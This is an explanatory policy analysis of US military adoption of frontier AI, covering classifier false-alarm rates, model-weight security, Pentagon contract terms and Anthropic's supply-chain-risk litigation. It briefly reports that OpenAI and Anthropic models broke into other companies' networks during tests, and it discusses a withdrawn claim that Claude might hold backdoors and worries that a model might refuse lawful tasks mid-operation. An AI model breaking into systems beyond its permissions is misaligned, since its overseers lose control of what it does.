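Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. If one request in 10,000 crosses a red line, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then 10 million requests would include 1,000 violations. The classifier would catch 900 and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so reviewers would read about 111 innocent requests for every real violation it caught. These rates are invented, but the number of requests is realistic. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, received tens of millions of prompts in its first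 five months, according to Edwards. On a secret network every reviewer would need a clearance, and OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of its cleared employees. The false-alarm rate could easily exceed 1% at first, because routine military work resembles the requests that public classifiers learn to block.

Classifiers are much more useful when the content itself is dangerous. Instructions for making a virus more transmissible look much the same whoever asks for them, and very few officials have a legitimate reason to ask. A classifier on a classified network could therefore obstruct someone seeking help with a biological weapon, while doing little to prevent unlawful surveillance. The software could require users to enter a case number or the legal authority for a sensitive request, which would give the classifier more information. A dishonest analyst could make one up, but an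 auditor could check it later.

### Does classified hosting protect the weights?

All of these safeguards stop working if somebody steals the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could avoid such costs and run the model without any monitoring for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

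The study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable of those agencies, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for data centres that builds on RAND's work. The study also identified 38 ways of attacking the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

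The Pentagon's impact levels were not designed with model theft in mind, so they can't be converted into these security levels. No model on a classified network appears to have a public security-level rating.

Such networks should still be harder to steal from than most commercial data centres. RAND assumed that a commercial model must always be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A model on a secret network has no public users, so it needs no internet connection. Frontier models also take up terabytes of storage, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice than a stolen document. Most users never need access to the weights, and RAND recommends interfaces that make copying difficult, so thousands of analysts could use a model without being able to steal it.

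Classified networks have leaked before. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, used the ordinary access that analysts had to copy hundreds of thousands of files from the Pentagon's secret-level network, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2010. An analyst with ordinary access to a well-designed AI system could not copy the model's weights, so the main insider risk to the weights comes from the administrators who maintain the servers.

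The developer still has its own copy of the model's weights, however secure the classified copy is. Suppose that over some period thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1% chance of stealing them from the classified network. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%. These figures are only illustrative, but improving the classified network could not bring the total below the developer's 10%.

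More copies of model weights are likely. Secret and top-secret networks are separate, so a model that serves both needs its weights on each, and the Pentagon wants models from several companies. In a later report on protecting the research ideas behind AI, RAND wrote that weights, unlike such ideas, can be "centralized and secured". Each new installation gives up some of that advantage. OpenAI's refusal to put its models on edge devices also helps protect the weights, because an enemy who captured a drone might be able to extract them, though the company justified the refusal by the danger of autonomous weapons.

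The harm from stolen weights depends on the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies, although a version that the government has retrained on military material would still be worth protecting. The theft of a model like Mythos would be the worst case, because it would give attackers the capability that Anthropic withheld from the public. A secure government installation can't prevent this while the developer keeps the same weights on less protected servers. The developer's servers, including those it uses for training, would need comparable protection.

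## What do the contracts let governments do with the models?

Classifiers and cleared staff can enforce only the limits the government has accepted. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are mostly secret, and what the public knows about them comes from one lawsuit, excerpts OpenAI published and a few press reports. The known terms let the military use the models for anything lawful. Some contracts list exceptions, but most of the exceptions repeat rules the military already had to follow.

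### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each award but had not promised to spend that much. At least Anthropic's and OpenAI's awards were "other transaction agreements". According to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*, these are legally binding but exempt from some of the regulations on ordinary contracts so that the military can pay for prototypes quickly. Poulson points out that they also don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database.

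The public knew little about the terms until The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their amendments. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which appears to cover almost any military use.

The released pages contain far more about what the companies must supply than about limits on the military. All four agreements have the information-sharing clause that gives the companies test data and mission briefings. Anthropic expected this exchange to affect the products, and when it announced its award, it said it planned to build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data".

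The companies also had to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of their own coming models so that the Pentagon could avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. She noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, since they know about their next models before anyone else. But their forecasts would be a poor substitute for outside testing, because predicting serious danger from a model makes it harder to sell.

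OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 extended its agreement to classified networks. It also lets OpenAI engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American military operations). The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. No released document on Google or xAI has such a section, but in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison is weak evidence so far.

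### "All lawful purposes"

Software companies usually set limits for their customers through a usage policy. An "all lawful purposes" term replaces those limits with the law, so the government may use the model for anything legal. Under Anthropic's 2024 arrangement, by contrast, uses banned by its policy stayed banned unless the company had written an exception.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the new term standard on 9 January 2026, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It isn't publicly clear whether the under secretary met the deadline, but companies had already accepted similar terms. OpenAI agreed to "all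 lawful purposes" and Google to "any lawful government purpose". According to Subject to Inquiry (2026), a proposed clause for civilian agencies would go further by giving the government an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose during the contract. This could make it very hard for a company to withdraw its model if it disliked how an agency used it.

Defense One (2026) interpreted the order to mean that military AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force. Hegseth considers this proper. Financial Express reported that he told senators Anthropic's conditions were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". The comparison is weaker for a product that might help choose the targets, but the argument behind it is serious. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while a technology company answers mainly to its owners.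 Even Khlaaf, a critic of these deals, told Biddle she was worried about private corporations making decisions in warfare that are the obligations of states.

The argument depends on laws covering the hard cases. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The department's own lawyers are also the first to judge what is lawful, and few disputes over secret operations reach a court.

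Where Congress has passed no law, the main limits are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change. In the January memo, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all AI guidance into line with his strategy. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The department was to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite behave as its makers intend.

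### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI published part of its agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after signing it, and added new wording on 2 March. It was defending the deal against critics at the time, so it presumably chose the strongest clauses it was free to publish.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | Does it go beyond existing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | No |
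| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No |
| Weapons testing | AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing, under a Pentagon directive of January 2023 | No, unless the Pentagon relaxes the directive |
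| Intelligence work | Handling of private information will comply with the Fourth Amendment, other named authorities and directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose | No |
| Monitoring | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with those authorities | Barely |
| Policing | No domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it | No |
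| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought commercially | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies (added 2 March) | The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement | Yes |

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Both applied to the Pentagon before OpenAI signed its contract. Repeating a law in the contract still has some value, because OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms. Otherwise, only courts, Congress or the Pentagon's own inspectors could respond.

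The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is less secure than the surveillance clause. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" the exclusion, but it does not appear in the contract language the company quoted.

OpenAI also claims that the agreement holds its models to today's standards even if the government later relaxes them. The published text supports this for weapons testing, where the clause gives the directive's exact date. The clause on directing weapons refers only to what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, with no date, and "applicable law" would ordinarily mean whatever law applies at the time. Unless the unpublished parts of the agreement have stronger wording, the Pentagon could loosen the limit on directing weapons by rewriting its own policy.

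### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's red line is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract prohibits this only when the model directs the weapons "independently" and some other rule already requires human control.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09. Warren quotes its requirement that the weapons be designed to allow the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not require a person to approve each strike. Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides which level is appropriate. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive requires human judgment, which a commander exercises when launching the weapon, and not human control. OpenAI's clause would then forbid almost nothing. OpenAI could reply that judgment over the use of force is a form of control. The published clauses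 define neither term.

The testing clause is more concrete, but it relies on testers the Pentagon may no longer have. According to the Brennan Center, the department has sharply cut its agency-wide testing of major weapons and assessment of the risk to civilians. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a related problem with the "safety and oversight protocols" in OpenAI's first clause. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. This was a small sample of more than 300 projects,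 some of them at an early stage, and there is no sign that they used OpenAI's models. Still, the principles are only a memo, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out, so a contract that refers to such protocols does not make them binding.

OpenAI's work on drone swarms shows how much depends on the meaning of "direct". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that the company was part of a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms that obey spoken orders, with its models translating voice commands into digital instructions. The contract's wording would allow this because a person gives the order, so the model is not directing the drones independently. It is less clear whether OpenAI's publicly stated red line would allow it. If an officer tells a swarm to search a valley and attack any vehicles there, the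 model passes on the order and the drones' own software may pick the targets. Google withdrew from the contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

### High-stakes decisions

OpenAI illustrates its third red line with "social credit", a system that scores citizens' behaviour and rewards or punishes them for it. The contract clause does not mention scoring. It only restates existing rules that require a human to approve certain decisions.

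Suppose the Pentagon used a model to rank employees as possible security risks. If a regulation requires an official to sign each withdrawal of a clearance, the model cannot withdraw one by itself. But if no regulation requires an official to choose which employees to investigate first, the clause lets the model make that choice. An official could apparently satisfy the clause by signing 500 of the model's recommendations in an afternoon.

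### Surveillance, and the case of purchased location data

OpenAI's first wording on surveillance left a large gap around data that agencies buy. Data brokers sell location records collected by phone apps. The surveillance laws that OpenAI cited mainly restrict how agencies intercept communications or force companies to hand over records, and they apply much less to purchases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company, but it did not rule on whether agencies may buy similar data. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. TechRadar noted that a model could sort such purchases into detailed profiles of individuals, making data that was once too bulky to use much more revealing. Noam Brown, an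 OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways in which AI could enable legal surveillance. Axios reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

In a hypothetical case, a military command buys the location records of every phone near a base in Texas. An analyst asks OpenAI's model which phones were at a protest outside the gate and where each phone is at night, which would reveal where the owners live.

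OpenAI's exclusion applies to intelligence agencies as organisations and does not cover the same work when another part of the military does it, so whether the analyst may use the model depends on who employs her. If she works for the NSA, the agency would need a new agreement. If she works on the intelligence staff of a military command, she could use the model under the existing agreement, because a command is not an intelligence agency. Fortune (2026) explained that military operations generally come under Title 10 of US law, while most work by the CIA and NSA comes under Title 50, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency does both kinds.

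The purchase was probably legal, so the general permission would cover the request unless another clause excluded it. Under the February wording, the analyst would need a defined foreign intelligence purpose, which she might supply by claiming that a foreign government had organised the protest. She could also argue that a search of one town over one weekend is not "unconstrained". The contract might well have allowed her request.

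The March wording would prohibit deliberately tracking particular people with commercially acquired data, at least if they are US persons. The new sentence explicitly covers such data and has no exception for foreign intelligence. The Pentagon could point to the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", and argue that the ban goes no further than the law does. That argument is weak because the law already allows many such purchases, and the reference to bought data would then have no effect. This is the only one of the three red lines for which the published contract clearly adds a limit.

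However, "US persons" in surveillance law means mainly citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student who lives in Texas and attends the protest might have no protection under the clause. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for searches that pick up Americans while targeting someone else. If the analyst studied phones at a foreign port and some belonged to American sailors, she would probably not break the contract. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its agreements allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

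The clause restricts OpenAI's system but not the data. The analyst could take the same location records to another company's model on the same network, so in practice the least restrictive supplier's terms determine what she can do.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. Anthropic was absent because it had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gave only general purposes, such as combining data faster and supporting decisions in complex operations.

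The Pentagon published none of the contracts. On 6 July Warren asked Hegseth for their full text and for an account of any terms the Pentagon had offered the eight companies but not Anthropic. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release a model. One of the eight said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to SecurityWeek.

More is known about Google's terms. Google agreed to them in late April and confirmed the deal a day later. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such an arrangement, The Next Web reported. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, citing reporting by The Information, says the parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight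 and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in explicitly including target selection, but weaker in most other respects. It uses "should not", which expresses an expectation, where OpenAI's contract uses "shall not". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that critics argued such commitments are not legally binding. The condition about human oversight can also be read as applying to both halves of the sentence, which would allow mass surveillance if a person supervised it. Google must help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request, Tom's Hardware reported, whereas OpenAI claims full control over its own. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, so either the Pentagon did not do so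 or Google accepted weaker ones.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI's clauses survived the May agreement unchanged, and Warren also asked about this. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company restated its three red lines in principles published in July and described them as part of its contracts. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated in September that the signed agreement reflects the red lines.

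xAI reached its own deal for classified systems in February, but no limits on the military's use of its Grok models appear to be public. The terms for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle may matter less, since much of their role is to host other companies' models. Nvidia could forbid certain uses in the licence for its open-weight models, but it could not check compliance.

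## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic refused the "all lawful purposes" term that OpenAI and Google accepted, insisting on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence systems and contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal court in California ruled for the company in August, but the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon a month later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

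### From negotiation to blacklist

The dispute grew out of an autumn 2025 plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. By January 2026, the company's rules for military customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Anthropic has also permitted weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), although its 2024 exceptions had ruled out weapons design. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

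From December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on legal grounds, writing that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Better models might one day resolve the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

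Michael later said that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic was apparently offering a way around its own rule, but the offer understandably alarmed the Pentagon, because an officer in the middle of an attack could hardly wait for a company to respond. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

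In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, this was the operation that one of its executives had asked a software vendor about.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act can compel companies to supply what national defence requires, so using it would be hard to reconcile with designating Anthropic a risk.

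Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which hosts Claude and also works for the Pentagon, to give up either Anthropic or its Pentagon work. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement the same day. American strikes on Iran also began that afternoon, and Claude reportedly helped analyse intelligence and plan operations, according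 to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the prohibition to defence contractors. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March.

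### Two laws with similar wording

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. Congress passed the law behind 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agency heads a similar power under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

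| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| To what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" the product or its data |
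| What the Pentagon must do first | Consult officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and nothing milder is available, and notify Congress | Make the same written finding and give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent security need can delay |
| Which court ruled | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, two votes to one |

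### Why Anthropic won in California

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) noted that Judge Rita Lin had sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on 26 March. In her final ruling, she held that the company did not fit the definition in § 3252. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, which is very different from an adversary subverting a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for an earlier version of the law described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

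The government's evidence was also thin, consisting of a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain backdoors. In court the government backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

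Michael had partly explained this distrust by complaining that Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". His complaint helped Lin conclude that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also pointed to conduct that made little sense if officials really feared sabotage. The government had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, had continued to negotiate, and was discussing joint work on Mythos, which the NSA had reportedly begun to use.

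Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting against Anthropic without first giving it a hearing. She found that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings exceeded his powers, since § 3252 covers only purchases for national security systems. But she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, ruled for some of the agencies it had sued, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

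### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

The appeals court was more reluctant to interfere from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The same three judges heard the full case in May. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

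The majority's reasoning began with the word "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, and none of those verbs implies a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress meant hostile acts, but the majority disagreed. Under its reading, Anthropic deliberately controls how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the company's reasons don't matter. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

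This reading is possible but very broad, because every software company arranges how its product works. The finding that Anthropic endangered national security therefore had to be the main limit on the law. The majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for this finding, relying on Claude's training, its past refusals and the question about the overseas operation.

Katsas described how Anthropic uses its constitution to teach Claude broad principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. In a passage that MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes, he wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits this way, and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage". In his summary, he mentioned refusals only in general terms, writing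 that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

The refusals that the government repeatedly raised in the California case are weak evidence about the Pentagon's own model, because they came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Claude Gov exists largely to avoid such refusals. Lin found no sign that the agency blamed Anthropic for malice or carelessness, or disliked how it had fixed the problem. Anthropic said that, outside the contract talks, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

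The two courts also described the question about the overseas operation differently. Katsas wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude, and that this left the Pentagon unsure Claude would perform as intended. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had commented to a vendor. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The majority only had to decide that the Pentagon had adequate reason to worry, not that Claude would fail. Even so, "dispute" seems a strong word for a question that Amodei had already settled.

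Model updates were a harder problem for the Pentagon, because it had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates that change its behaviour. But any update would have to pass the Pentagon's own tests first, so Anthropic couldn't introduce one during an operation without the Pentagon's knowledge.

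The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public advocacy, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had skipped steps that FASCSA requires before an exclusion, but Mondaq reports that the majority considered this a harmless error because Anthropic's reply would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That is probably true, but this reasoning makes the right to respond least useful against an official who has already decided.

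Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao.

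### How both rulings can stand

The appeals court said the rulings were compatible because one law covers "any person" who manipulates a product, while the other covers "an adversary" who subverts one. An openly stubborn contractor can fall under the first law but not the second. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the distinction similarly.

The wording of the laws cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution, though, because both applied the same First Amendment to largely the same events. Lin thought the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the majority thought the Pentagon had reacted to a failed negotiation. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which look much more like punishment than a decision to stop buying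 a product does.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but it cannot stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Mondaq notes that contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. If such an order applied to a shipbuilder's navy contract, the company could not use Claude to write the ship's software, but it could still use Claude for payroll. Proving that the two uses are separate could be expensive, so some firms will probably drop Claude altogether.

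Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that the panel had ignored evidence of retaliation. Its supporters included Catholic theologians and former national security officials, among them Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with the majority's definition of "manipulate", which could apply to almost any software supplier.

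The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

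### Moving away from Claude

Civilian agencies reacted within days of Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the day he gave it, and the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's models.

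The Pentagon could not move as quickly. According to The UnPopulist, Claude had been the only frontier model cleared for classified networks from late 2024 until the OpenAI and xAI deals of early 2026, although intelligence agencies also had Microsoft's older GPT-4 system. The 180 days ran out on 1 September. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities was 30 September. The department was still preparing to move its classified work that month. Lin's March injunction and the testing of new models may have slowed the process.

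Its replacements were to come from the eight companies that the Pentagon approved in May. When Michael called it irresponsible to rely on any one partner, he in effect admitted that the earlier arrangement had been a mistake. He was right, but this weakens the case against Anthropic, because one supplier's refusal is an inconvenience if commanders can switch to another model and endangers operations mainly when they can't.

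### What each side gets right

The Pentagon reasonably claims that a commander must know in advance whether a system will work. Claude's training rests on broad principles, and nobody can list every situation in which they might lead it to refuse. Suppose an air-defence crew uses software built on Claude to sort incoming missiles, and the model stops because the task resembles autonomous killing. The crew might have seconds to find an alternative. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but not that it can supply a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses.

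Anthropic can reply that this is a reason to buy another product. It had disclosed its limits, offered to help with the transition and left the Pentagon free to test every model. A designation also affects what other companies may use in their Pentagon work. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The concern about refusals also applies to its competitors. GPT 5.2 refused far more often than Claude in EdgeRunner's test, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI.

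Michael's email of 4 March is probably the best evidence for Anthropic. If the Pentagon was "very close" to a contract the day after the designation, agreeing on a few sentences would apparently have made the company acceptable again. The government could answer that a signed promise would have removed the risk of Anthropic training its limits into future models, but the promise would not have removed the need for testing, which was already possible. On the public record, the designation looks more like pressure to sign than protection against a dangerous product. Whether FASCSA permits such pressure is a separate question, on which the majority's reading stands unless the full court changes it.

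Anthropic kept its red lines, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel the company to supply an unrestricted Claude. But the Pentagon could still get AI for the uses Anthropic excluded, because other developers had accepted broader terms. It would take several developers refusing the same uses, or an act of Congress, to limit what the military does with AI.

The majority's reasoning makes even one company's refusal harder to enforce. Anthropic cannot enforce its usage policy on a classified network, where training is the only safeguard that works without the customer's cooperation. The majority treated that training as manipulation. Katsas's examples of tasks that Anthropic has disabled include making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Nobody suggests that the Pentagon objected to those refusals, and a defence secretary would still have to justify calling them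 a security risk. But they also count as manipulation under the majority's definition, so a developer worried about its government contracts might hesitate before training its models to refuse more tasks.

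## How did the US government come to decide who may use the strongest models?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut down its two strongest models, and then let selected organisations use one of them again. Three months earlier, Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the government may do with a model. No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The government has instead relied on a new and disputed reading of export law, and on requests that companies have so far accepted.

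### Mythos and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

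These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but outsiders can examine the examples it described because the software's maintainers had already patched them. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash will let it prove later what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

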